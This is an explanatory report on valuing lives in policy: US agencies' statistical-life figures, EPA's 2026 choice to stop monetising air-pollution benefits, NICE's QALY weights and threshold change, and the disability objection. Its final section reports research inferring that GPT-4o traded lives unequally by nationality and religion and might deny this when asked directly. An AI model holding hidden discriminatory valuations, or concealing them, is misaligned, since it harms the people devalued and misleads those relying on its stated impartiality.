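The US Department of Transportation has revised its figure more readily, starting from $2.5 million in 1993. Gribbin (2008), in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, raised it to $5.8 million, and the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set it at $9.1 million for a base year of 2012. Since then the department has updated the figure only for prices and real incomes. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in effect since March 2026, gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025.

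The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) arrived at nearly the same number from a different review. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) starts from a literature review that found suitable values between $4.2 million and $13.7 million at 2013 prices and incomes. HHS uses the midpoint, $9.0 million, as its central estimate. It then raises all three figures by about 55 percent to account for twelve years of inflation and income growth, assuming an income elasticity of 1. For deaths prevented in 2026, the central estimate is $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The benefits of a rule costing $10 million per death prevented would exceed its costs at the central estimate but not at the low one.

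The UK Department for Transport publishes a value of preventing a fatality, which adds medical costs and lost output to what people would pay for safety.

| Body | Value | Price year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | Mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates from 1974 to 1991 |
| US transport department | $14.2 million | 2025 | 2013 guidance, updated for prices and incomes |
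| HHS | $14.1 million | 2025 | Midpoint of a range from a 2016 review, updated for prices and incomes |
| UK transport department | just under £2 million | 2018 | Surveys of the public, plus medical costs and lost output |

Some of the gap between the American figures arises because they use different years' prices. For 2022, the transport department's value was still about 17 percent above EPA's, at $12.5 million. The transport department's value is close to HHS's, but this doesn't strongly confirm either, since both departments started at about $9 million in 2012 or 2013 and have made similar adjustments since. An AI system told to use "the official US value" would still have to choose an agency.

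The gap with Britain is much larger. The US transport department's value for 2018 was $10.5 million, about four times the British one at that year's exchange rate. Americans earn more on average, but far less than four times as much. Differences in method probably explain part of the rest, since surveys tend to give lower values than wage studies.

### One value for every income and age

Both governments use a single value for rich and poor citizens. Because willingness to pay rises with income, a uniform value counts safety improvements for poorer people as worth more than they would pay for them. As with the drivers' sensor, whether this helps them depends on who pays. A rule that raises their water bills can pass a cost-benefit test and still take money they would rather have spent on something else. Governments also apply equal values only within their own borders. No American agency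 lowers the VSL for a poor county, but few economists object when a poorer country uses a lower VSL than the United States.

Age has been more contentious. In 2003 EPA applied a lower value to people over 65 in its analysis of the Clear Skies air-pollution plan. According to comments by Kniesner and Viscusi in the Federal Register (2026), the public outcry over this "senior discount" has led agencies to avoid the practice ever since. The evidence on age has been mixed. EPA's review cites wage studies in which the VSL peaks in middle age, others in which it rises with age, and a survey in which people aged 70 and over offered 20 percent less, a difference that could have been due to chance. The low values that Ketcham and colleagues later found for Americans over 66 strengthen the empirical case for a discount, but they do not resolve the ethical objection, which EPA also records, that lower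 values for some groups imply less protection for them.

Official guidance on age is not entirely consistent. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age but also suggests that they consider reporting values per life year, which make the value of preventing a death depend on age. HHS divides its $14.1 million by 23.1, the discounted years an average 40-year-old has left, and gets $611,000 a year. At that rate, preventing the death of somebody with 10 discounted years left is worth $6.1 million, and preventing the death of a child with 29 is worth $17.7 million. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) confines this kind of calculation to sensitivity analysis, which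 tests how far a result depends on an assumption, for rules that mostly affect the very young or the very old.

The value for children cannot be estimated from wage data, because children do not have jobs. Circular A-4 says only that it should be at least as high as the value for adults. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, went further in guidance that its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to publish (CPSC 2024). The guidance had analysts test their results with a VSL of about $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure, because parents in several surveys would pay more to reduce a risk to their child than to reduce the same risk to themselves.

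The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. It argued that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that all four concerned illness rather than dangerous products. It also objected that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. A co-author of the review behind the guidance had made similar criticisms. These are good reasons to doubt a multiplier of exactly two, but not reasons to think that the correct multiplier is one. The commission returned to a single value because other agencies use one and because it feared losing in court, neither of which is evidence about the correct multiplier. It added that it could still openly prioritize children's safety as a matter of policy, without building that priority into the VSL.

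### Lives saved in the future

Many rules cut exposure to a pollutant today and prevent deaths decades later. EPA's advisers recommended discounting those deaths at the same rate as other future benefits and costs. Suppose a rule prevents one death 30 years from now. HHS assumes that its VSL grows by 1.117 percent a year as incomes rise, so by then it would be about $19.7 million. That is worth $8.1 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent, but only $2.6 million at 7 percent. If the rule costs $5 million now, its benefits would exceed its costs at the 3 percent rate but not at the 7 percent rate.

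The usual defense of discounting is that people will pay less to avoid a distant risk than an immediate one. Another argument is practical: if analysts discounted costs but not lives, postponing a safety program would always seem to improve it, because its discounted cost would shrink while the number of lives it saved stayed the same. Both arguments are stronger for the delayed illnesses of people alive today than for people not yet born, since nobody can observe how an unborn person would trade money against risk. Choosing a discount rate for people not yet born is mostly a judgment about what one generation owes another.

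### When administrations change the rules

EPA's air office cut its VSL in 2004 without changing the agency's official guidance. It used $5.5 million, the midpoint of a $1 million to $10 million range drawn from two reviews of wage studies. In 2006 dollars this was $6.6 million, about 11 percent below the official $7.4 million. Some evidence supported the new figure. The reviews covered more studies than the 26 on EPA's list, and a third review, which Bryan Hubbell co-wrote, found a mean of $5.4 million. But the air office never put its figure through scientific peer review.

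MSNBC's *How to value life?* (2008) reported that EPA's water division did not adopt the cut. A death from contaminated water therefore counted for more in EPA's analyses than a death from dirty air. EPA later went back to the reviewed figure for all its rules, which restored consistency but meant relying on older studies.

The White House guidance went through a similar reversal. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 sets discount rates of 3 and 7 percent but leaves the choice of VSL to agencies, noting that studies had found values from $1 million to $10 million. In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a revision that lowered the main rate to 2 percent, which raises the value of the death 30 years away to $10.9 million. The revision also allowed agencies to give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. At the recommended elasticity of 1.4, a dollar for someone on half the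 median income would count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone on the median. Analysts who applied such weights to a uniform VSL would risk favoring poorer people twice, since the uniform value already exceeds what poorer people would pay.

President Trump revoked the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) argues that any Republican administration would probably have done the same, because the main changes made it easier for regulations to pass a cost-benefit test. Administrations of both parties had used the 2003 version for about two decades. That record suggests that analysts can rely on guidance for long only if both parties can tolerate it, though it doesn't prove that the 2003 discount rates were right.

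### EPA's January 2026 decision

On January 12, 2026, EPA released a final rule on pollution from new gas-burning turbines. In the rule's economic analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, and ozone. The agency will still estimate tons of emissions, and it plans to return to dollar values once it is confident enough in its modeling. The change will apply to everything the air office proposes, according to an internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

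EPA's main argument is that its past analyses gave the public a false sense of precision by publishing single figures, even though every step is uncertain, from the number of deaths that a given level of pollution causes to the VSL and the discount rate. Hubbell, who once led the EPA team responsible for its benefits software, and Alan Krupnick replied for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They point out that the agency has published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades. Its software calculates percentiles for the number of deaths and their dollar value. After a 2002 recommendation from the National Academies, EPA also questioned experts about the link between particles and deaths and used their answers in dozens of analyses. If single figures mislead people, wider or more prominent ranges would fix the problem without removing the benefits from the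 analyses.

The agency was also much less strict about costs. Hubbell and Krupnick complain that its discussion of cost uncertainty takes up one short paragraph, and the rest of the analysis supports their complaint. EPA did not know how many operators would build the large, efficient turbines that the rule favors, so it assumed two to four every five years. It also assumed a gas price, and on that basis estimated that the rule would save industry $33.8 million to $87.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate. The savings include 30 years of fuel for each turbine, but the emissions estimates stop in 2032. If EPA could publish a dollar range for fuel savings under these conditions, it could also publish one for health benefits.

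Another argument is that the agency lacks the confidence to put a monetary value on deaths. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that economists have estimated VSLs for about five decades, that expert panels have repeatedly reviewed the results, and that other agencies still use them. Long use shows that officials accept the method, but it cannot rule out biases in wage studies or in which results journals publish. A better answer is that many decisions do not depend on a precise VSL.

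EPA estimated that the tighter limit on fine particles it set in 2024 would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion and up to $77 of benefits for each dollar spent. Those upper estimates imply a total cost of about $600 million, or roughly $135,000 per death prevented. If the limit prevented only a tenth as many deaths, the cost would be about $1.3 million per death, as low as the lowest of EPA's 26 estimates of the value of a statistical life. The Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering cost when it sets this limit, so the calculation could only inform the public.

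EPA has a stronger case about air that already meets the national limits. The agency regards those limits as the line between clean and unacceptable air, and says that the effects of pollution are harder to measure below them. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the limits are policy decisions and that pollution below them still does harm. Most of the experts EPA consulted found no safe threshold, and some recent studies suggest that each extra unit of particles does more damage at low levels than at high ones. But Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the relationship between particle levels and harm is less certain below 8 micrograms per cubic meter. This uncertainty is a good reason to report benefits above and below the limit separately, as EPA has done before.

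EPA also noted that reductions in fine particles and ozone supplied most of the benefits, even of rules aimed at other pollutants. Hubbell and Krupnick think this is acceptable because an analysis should count all the important effects of a rule, whether or not they were its purpose. They give the example of the 55 mph speed limit, which was meant to save fuel but also reduced road deaths. EPA's guidelines call for counting unintended harms as well as unintended benefits, so leaving out only the benefits would be harder to defend than leaving out both.

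Hubbell and Krupnick do not respond directly to one of EPA's better technical points. The agency often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert, so the average can be badly wrong for a particular rule. More detailed modeling of where pollution travels would address this. When that is too expensive, a range based on high-harm and low-harm locations would at least show how much location matters.

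The missing dollar values may have made little difference to the turbine rule. EPA expects the rule's effect on emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, to range from a cut of about 765 tons to an increase of about 220 tons over eight years, so the benefits could be small or even negative. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that EPA had valued the benefits of the stricter 2024 proposal at $27 million to $92 million a year. The decision matters more for larger rules and for repeals of existing ones.

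### Where things stood at the end of 2026

A spokesperson told Carrier Management (2026) that EPA still considers and values effects on health even when it does not express them in dollars. The law may allow EPA to leave out dollar values. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush and now works for the law firm Bracewell (2026), says that neither the Clean Air Act nor any court ruling requires them, as long as the agency discusses the benefits and explains its decision. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reports that the head of EPA, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that the agency was developing a more precise method and hoped to win its science advisers' support for it. EPA does not appear to have issued the method by early December.

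EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit on fine particles, but the court upheld it in June, according to *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, a statement from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the limit. Outside analysts have begun to publish the kind of figures that EPA used to produce. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the government's climate standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution.

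EPA has not withdrawn its VSL. Two weeks after the turbine rule, it still recommended on its website using the standard figure in every analysis that counts prevented deaths. HHS and the transport department raised their VSLs in March. Federal analysts can now count a death prevented by a car-safety rule as a $14.2 million benefit, while EPA assigns no dollar value in its analysis to deaths prevented by reducing fine particles or ozone.

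## How health systems price a year of healthy life

To compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, a health service needs a weight for each state of health and a limit on what it will pay for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In England, the weights come from surveys of the public, and ministers now decide the limit.

### From a questionnaire to a weight

NICE prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels from no problems to extreme problems. The answers can describe 3,125 health states.

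Patients describe their health state, but members of the public decide how bad it is. Researchers interview a sample of the UK population about some of the states, then fit a model, called a value set, that gives every state a weight.

NICE accepts only weights that come from choices, and the best-known method is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes ten years in some state, followed by death, and offers a shorter life in full health instead, varying its length until the respondent finds the two equally good. Someone who values ten years of severe pain the same as seven healthy years gives that pain a weight of 0.7.

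Some states seem worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer can describe ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and ask how many healthy years alone would be just as good. A respondent who answers five would give up five healthy years to avoid ten in the bad state, so the state's weight is −0.5.

Other surveys use a standard gamble, in which respondents choose between living in the state for certain and a treatment that might cure or kill them. If they would accept the treatment only when its chance of success is at least 70 percent, the weight is 0.7. Answers under each method also depend on things other than health. People who dislike gambling will refuse the risky treatment, which makes the state look better than they think it is. The state looks worse when people care little about distant years and so readily trade them away.

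A QALY weight is therefore an average of stated preferences rather than observed choices, and the people who answered may never have had the illness. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind UK regulations, lists this among the objections to QALYs in *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). An average from the general public is a defensible basis for spending public money, but a poor guide for one patient. An AI system that helps somebody choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one could ask that person the time trade-off question directly.

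### What one more QALY costs

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, who is 55 and has a quality-of-life weight of 0.61 because of pain, anxiety and trouble walking. Without treatment she would live three more years, or 1.83 QALYs. A new treatment would raise her weight to 0.97 and let her live for five years, or 4.85 QALYs. The gain is 3.02 QALYs, of which 1.08 come from better health in the three years she would have lived anyway and 1.94 from the two extra years.

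If a drug costs £9,600 more than existing care and adds 0.3 QALY, it costs an extra £32,000 per QALY (£9,600 ÷ 0.3). That is above NICE's old range of £20,000 to £30,000 but within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that replaced it in April 2026.

NICE gives extra weight to severe illness. It estimates how many QALYs patients lose compared with people of the same age and sex without the condition. If they lose at least 12, or a large enough share of their expected QALYs, NICE multiplies the gain from treatment by 1.2. If they lose 18 or more, it multiplies the gain by 1.7. With the higher multiplier, the 0.3 QALY counts as 0.51 and the drug costs about £18,800 per QALY, so it would have passed under the old range too. At the top of the new range, NICE can accept a cost of up to £59,500 per unadjusted QALY for the most severely ill patients.

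The weights themselves can matter more than the threshold. Until 2026 NICE used weights from interviews held in the early 1990s. It rejected a set that researchers published for England in 2018, after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modeling, and waited for a new study. To see what the new weights would do, NICE (2026) commissioned a reanalysis of 39 past decisions:

| Type of drug | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
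|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | +14% | −12% |
| Other drugs that extend life | +10% | −9% |
| Other drugs that do not extend life | −37% | +59% |

Total QALYs rose in every appraisal, with or without the new drug, so years of illness now count for more. Drugs that keep ill people alive therefore gain more QALYs, while drugs that only relieve symptoms gain fewer, because the weight given to a year of illness is already closer to that of full health. The typical change would raise the £32,000 drug's cost per QALY to about £51,000 if it treats migraine and lower it to about £28,000 if it treats cancer.

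The 59 percent comes from only 11 results. NICE also points out that most of these drugs add very few QALYs, so a small price cut could bring the ratio back down. NICE had adopted the new weights by late August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), a post for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body. The ABPI wants careful monitoring because patients could lose access to drugs that relieve symptoms without extending life.

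### What people would pay for a QALY

A threshold can mean two different things, as *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* explains. It can be the most that people would pay for a QALY, or it can be the cost at which the health system already produces QALYs with the care that a new treatment would displace. The rule for using it looks the same in both cases. A health system should fund a treatment if

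T × ΔQ − Δc > 0

where T is the threshold, ΔQ the QALYs gained and Δc the extra cost. For the £9,600 drug, a T of £70,000 gives a net benefit of £11,400, and a T of £13,000 gives a net loss of £5,700.

Both values of T could be correct at once. If people would pay £70,000 for a QALY and the National Health Service (NHS) can produce one for £13,000, the country would gain from a larger health budget, so a government setting that budget needs the higher figure. But as long as the budget is fixed, buying QALYs at £32,000 each means losing more of them elsewhere than the purchase gains, so the body spending the budget needs the lower figure.

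Estimates of what people in the UK would pay for a QALY vary widely. *The social value of a QALY* reports estimates from two methods. The first spread the official value of preventing a road death over the years and quality of life that a typical victim loses, which gave £10,000 to £70,000 per QALY depending on the model. The second used a survey of people's willingness to pay, and most ways of combining the answers gave between £18,000 and about £40,000.

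The Treasury's Green Book values a year of healthy life at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as a minister confirmed in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). That is far below the $611,000 per life year that HHS uses in the United States. The UK health department uses the £70,000 figure to compare policy options, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee. The NICE committees that the department oversees use half that figure or less. POST defends the difference by arguing that the Green Book figure estimates value to society, while NICE's range reflects the limits of the NHS budget.

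Green Book analysts also discount future health more slowly than other benefits, at 1.5 percent a year instead of 3.5 percent. HM Treasury reasons that an extra pound matters less to people as they grow richer, but an extra year of life still matters just as much. A QALY gained 20 years from now is therefore worth about £52,000 today, compared with about £35,000 at the standard rate.

### What other patients lose

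Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how much health the NHS gives up when it funds something new. They estimated that it lost one QALY for every £12,936 in 2008. Zamora and Towse (2023) examine the calculation in detail in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*.

Claxton and colleagues compared 152 local health areas, which together spent nearly all of England's health budget, and divided the spending into 23 clinical categories such as cancer. They estimated how much an area's death rate in a category falls when it spends more. Because areas with sicker people get more money, they used census data on local social conditions to isolate differences in spending that should affect deaths only through the care the money pays for. They then converted the deaths prevented into QALYs.

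The researchers calculated an 89 percent chance that the true figure is below £20,000 and a 97 percent chance that it is below £30,000. But these probabilities cover only the statistical error in the link between spending and deaths, not the uncertainty in the assumptions needed to convert deaths into QALYs. The central estimate assumes that each person whose death the NHS prevents lives another 4.5 years. If they live only two more years, the figure rises to £29,314. If a year's spending keeps improving patients' health for as long as their disease lasts, the figure falls to £2,018.

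An even larger uncertainty concerns quality of life, which the NHS does not routinely measure. In a later version of the calculation, by Lomas and colleagues, an extra £10 million produces 694 QALYs, or one for every £14,410. Only 194 of these come from preventing deaths. The other 500 depend on the assumption that spending reduces the burden of illness by the same proportion as deaths. Zamora and Towse doubt this, because the NHS gives priority to preventing deaths and much illness may not respond to treatment. If spending improves quality of life only half as much as assumed, a QALY costs £22,497. In the implausible case that it does not improve quality of life at all, a QALY costs £51,546.

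| Figure for England | What it measures | Amount per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's range since April 2026 | Limit on spending for most new drugs | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| Claxton and colleagues, central estimate | Cost of a QALY from displaced care | £12,936 |
| Claxton and colleagues, lowest and highest | The same | £2,018 to £29,314 |
| Lomas and colleagues | The same | £5,000 to £15,000 |
| Martin and colleagues | The same | £5,000 to £10,000 |
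| Zamora and Towse, with half the effect on quality of life | The same | £22,497 |
| *The social value of a QALY*, survey | What people would pay | £18,000 to about £40,000 |
| Green Book | Value to society | £70,000 |

Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, say that estimates of displaced health have converged remarkably across methods and data. But the later studies reuse the earlier one's method of converting deaths into QALYs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zamora and Towse show that the £12,936 estimate is much less certain than the published probabilities suggest, but not that it is too low, because nobody has good data on how much NHS spending improves quality of life.

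Even so, their alternatives offer little support for the top of the new range. Suppose 1,000 patients gain 300 QALYs from the £32,000-per-QALY drug, at a total extra cost of £9.6 million. Other patients lose about 740 QALYs under Claxton and colleagues' central cost-per-QALY estimate and about 330 under their highest, so total health falls in both cases.

One reason for caution is that all these estimates describe the NHS between 2003 and 2013, and prices have risen since. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue against adding inflation, because the cost per QALY measures how productive the NHS is, not the price of a fixed basket of goods. They are right that adding inflation cannot show what a QALY costs now, but an estimate left in 2008 pounds cannot either, so the NHS needs a new one.

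*Beyond the Margin* (2026), a conference paper, finds that the average QALY attributable to the NHS costs more than £35,000. That average includes spending that was never meant to produce many QALYs, such as care that preserves the dignity of people who cannot get better. The relevant figure for NICE's decisions is the cost of a QALY in the services that shrink when money goes to new drugs, which could be far below the average.

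### How England's threshold changed

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues trace NICE's old range to the judgment of the people who set up the system, at a time when no estimates of displaced health existed. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* finds the same for other well-known thresholds, including $50,000 per QALY in the United States and the World Health Organization's one to three times a country's income per person. If these thresholds had any basis, it seems to have been what people would pay for their own health.

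The range stayed the same from 1999 until 2026, despite inflation. In 2025 the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, called for NICE to double the threshold, and some companies threatened to withdraw investment from the UK. On December 1, 2025, the government announced a pharmaceuticals deal with the United States. British drug exports to the United States would face no tariff, and in return the UK would spend about 25 percent more on new medicines and raise NICE's range, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025). The tariff promise lasts at least three years, and the UK also committed to double its spending on medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of national income, according to the Office of Health Economics' *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*.

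Ministers had no power to order the change, so the government introduced new rules that let them direct NICE on the threshold for new drugs, including those for very rare diseases. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) sets out these rules, which also remove NICE's duty to consult the public on changes that follow from such a direction. Of the 203 people and organizations that responded to the proposals, 76 percent opposed dropping this duty. Many feared political interference. The government made no material changes to the proposals, and NICE began using the new range in April.

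The new range applies to appraisals already under way, but NICE will not reopen old refusals because of it. For now it covers only technology appraisals, which are mostly of medicines, and not NICE's clinical guidelines. A drug and a talking therapy with the same cost per QALY can therefore face different limits.

The government mainly argues that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, which is a decision for elected politicians. The Department of Health and Social Care adds that letting ministers set only this number protects NICE's independence over everything else, such as how it measures health and judges evidence. The government also expects patients to get drugs that NICE would have refused on cost alone, and hopes that drug companies will invest more in the UK. NICE (2025) already recommended 91 percent of the medicines it evaluated, about 70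 a year, and expected the change to add three to five.

Critics reply that the deal will do more harm than good by taking money from other care. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that if the deal costs the NHS £1 billion a year, the care it displaces would mean about 4,500 more deaths and a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs a year, which implies about £8,300 per QALY. At Claxton and colleagues' £12,936 per QALY, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs, and at their upper figure about 34,000. None of these figures subtract what patients gain from the new drugs. The direction of the net effect is more certain than its size.

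Much of the extra money may not buy extra health. A company whose drug adds 0.3 QALY could charge up to £9,000 more than existing care costs when the limit was £30,000, and can charge up to £10,500 more now that the limit is £35,000. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the rise would just make healthcare more expensive. She said the Treasury would need to cover a reported cost of £3 billion. If it did, other NHS patients would lose less, but taxpayers or other public services would still pay.

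The Office of Health Economics, a research organization in London where Towse works, takes a position between the two. It welcomes a formal way to change the threshold and agrees that ministers may consider goals such as innovation and growth. But it asks what evidence supported a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 and wants a public process for bringing evidence to ministers before the next change.

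The government has a good case that politicians should decide how much to spend on health and whether to accept worse health in return for exports. But a ministerial direction cannot settle the factual question of what a given sum would achieve elsewhere in the NHS. The new range mixes that political choice with the factual estimate, since part of it is a price Britain paid for a trade deal. An AI system that took £35,000 as England's estimate of what a healthy year is worth would misread it, and the mistake would spread if many systems used the same figure.

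Early results cover only the benefits. In November 2026 the ABPI estimated that the higher threshold could help 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Nobody can name the patients who lose care as a result, because they are spread across waiting lists and clinics nationwide.

### Very rare diseases

NICE accepts far higher costs for some treatments of very rare diseases, generally up to £100,000 per QALY, or up to £300,000 if the treatment adds enough healthy life. The US deal did not change this range. POST gives three reasons for the higher limits: the difficulty of gathering evidence from very few patients, the wish to encourage research, and fair access to treatment.

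*Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* calculates how much health other patients lose as a result. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £5,000 to £15,000, each one bought at the rare-disease rates displaces 6 to 60 QALYs elsewhere. The argument about evidence justifies accepting more uncertainty about how well a drug works, but not paying ten times as much for the same expected benefit. Fairness might justify a higher price if people with rare diseases would otherwise get no treatment. The size of the premium would then show how much health NICE is willing to give up for fairness. Many respondents to the government's proposals complained of a "cliff edge", because a drug that narrowly misses the rare-disease program has to meet the ordinary threshold.

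### The disability objection

An extra year of life counts for fewer QALYs if the person who lives it is disabled. Suppose one treatment gives ten more years to people in full health, and another gives ten more years to people whose paralysis has a weight of 0.6. The first adds 10 QALYs per person and the second adds 6. At £30,000 per QALY, a health service would pay up to £300,000 to save someone in the first group but only £180,000 to save someone in the second. Disabled people then suffer both from the condition and from the lower value placed on their survival. The weights may also be too low, since people who have never been paralyzed may imagine paralysis as worse than it is for people who live with it.

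US law reflects this objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or how much it pays. The ban also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. When Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it also barred the program from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. In 2024 the federal health department applied a related rule to organizations that receive its funding. An AI system that helped Medicare decide on coverage could not lawfully use NICE's method.

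These laws do not stop private bodies from calculating QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an independent US organization that assesses drug prices, still uses $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY as its standard, according to *Health Technology Assessment Process for Oncology Drugs*. But it also reports the cost per equal-value life year, a measure that counts each added year of life equally, whatever the patient's underlying health. On this measure, both groups in the example gain equally.

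The equal-value life year also has a drawback. Suppose two drugs each give patients ten more years, but one leaves them in severe pain, with a quality weight of 0.5, and the other leaves them comfortable, with a weight of 0.9. The first drug yields 5 QALYs and the second yields 9. Both drugs score the same in equal-value life years, although nearly every patient, disabled or not, would prefer the second. Reporting both measures lets decision makers see when the choice of measure affects the result.

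Defenders of QALYs also point out that relief from pain counts as much for a disabled person as for anyone else, and that low weights make treatments for disabling conditions look valuable. Raising the weight for paralysis from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the value of ten extra years with it from 6 QALYs to 8, but it would halve the benefit of a cure, from 0.4 QALY a year to 0.2. NICE's new weights have had both effects. NICE expects them to help people with cancer, which counts as a disability in British law, and warns that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis could lose out.

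A more direct remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and give some patients' QALYs extra value. NICE's severity multiplier does this, and committees can also depart from the standard method when they think it treats a group unfairly. The multiplier helps disabled people whose condition takes away enough healthy life to qualify. It doesn't help someone with a milder lifelong disability who develops an unrelated illness, because NICE measures severity by the illness under treatment. For that person, the equal-value life year is the better measure when treatment extends life, and the ordinary QALY already works well when treatment only relieves symptoms.

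## What exchange rates AI models apply when none is given

Nobody publishes the exchange rates that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses when its instructions give none, so people can't look them up and object to them as they can with NICE's threshold. Researchers have to infer the rates from the model's choices, much as economists infer a VSL from workers' job choices.

The simplest test of the AI dispatcher would be to vary the price of the collision sensor. The sensor removes a 1-in-50,000 risk of death, so if the dispatcher buys it at $200 per driver and rejects it at $250, its implied VSL is between $10 million and $12.5 million. Most researchers have instead used a method that can also compare outcomes that have no price.

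### From paired choices to a rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times with the descriptions in each order, because a model with no clear preference may keep picking the same letter.

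They then gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, chosen to match the model's answers as closely as possible. The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average utility are each chosen half the time. If x's average utility is 1.15 units higher and both spreads are 1, x is chosen about 79 percent of the time.

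An exchange rate also requires quantities. The researchers therefore described different numbers of people in each country being saved from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, and a and b differ between countries. The exchange rate comes from the numbers of people saved at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 for country A and 0 for country B. Saving one person in A then has a utility of 1.15. Saving N people in B has a utility of 0.5 × ln(N), which reaches 1.15 when N is 10, so the exchange rate is ten lives in B for one in A.

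Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. They add that asking the model directly may produce a denial that it favors any country's people.

The calculation can turn modest differences in choices into large ratios. In the example, the model picks one person in A over one person in B 79 percent of the time. If it picked the person in A 55 percent of the time, the gap in utility would be about 0.18 instead of 1.15, and the exchange rate would be 1.4 instead of 10. A ten-to-one rate therefore doesn't mean the model nearly always favors one group.

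These rates also differ from a VSL. On a logarithmic curve, saving 20 people instead of 10 adds only as much utility as saving two instead of one, while an agency that uses a VSL counts every prevented death equally. The experiment also didn't produce a price for a life. The researchers included sums of money among the outcomes, but the lead author later explained that nearly all the sums ranked below saving anyone.

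### What happens to the other group

The ten-to-one figure drew criticism online soon after it appeared. One critic, who reran the published code, pointed out that the question omitted what would happen to the group the model did not choose. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the one it rates as better, without assuming that the other people would die.

The critic rewrote the question so that each option described both groups. For example, one option became 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, and the other became the reverse. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality:

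| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original question | Question that states both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The lead author replied that the two questions describe different states of the world, so different answers are no surprise, and that the original comparison already implied that only one group would be saved. But if GPT-4o had understood the original that way, stating explicitly that only one group would be saved should have made little difference. The rewritten question is also closer to the decisions in which exchange rates matter, since a ministry can't spend the same money on two groups' safety. The lower ratios are therefore better evidence of how GPT-4o would divide a budget, although neither question is much like a real budget decision.

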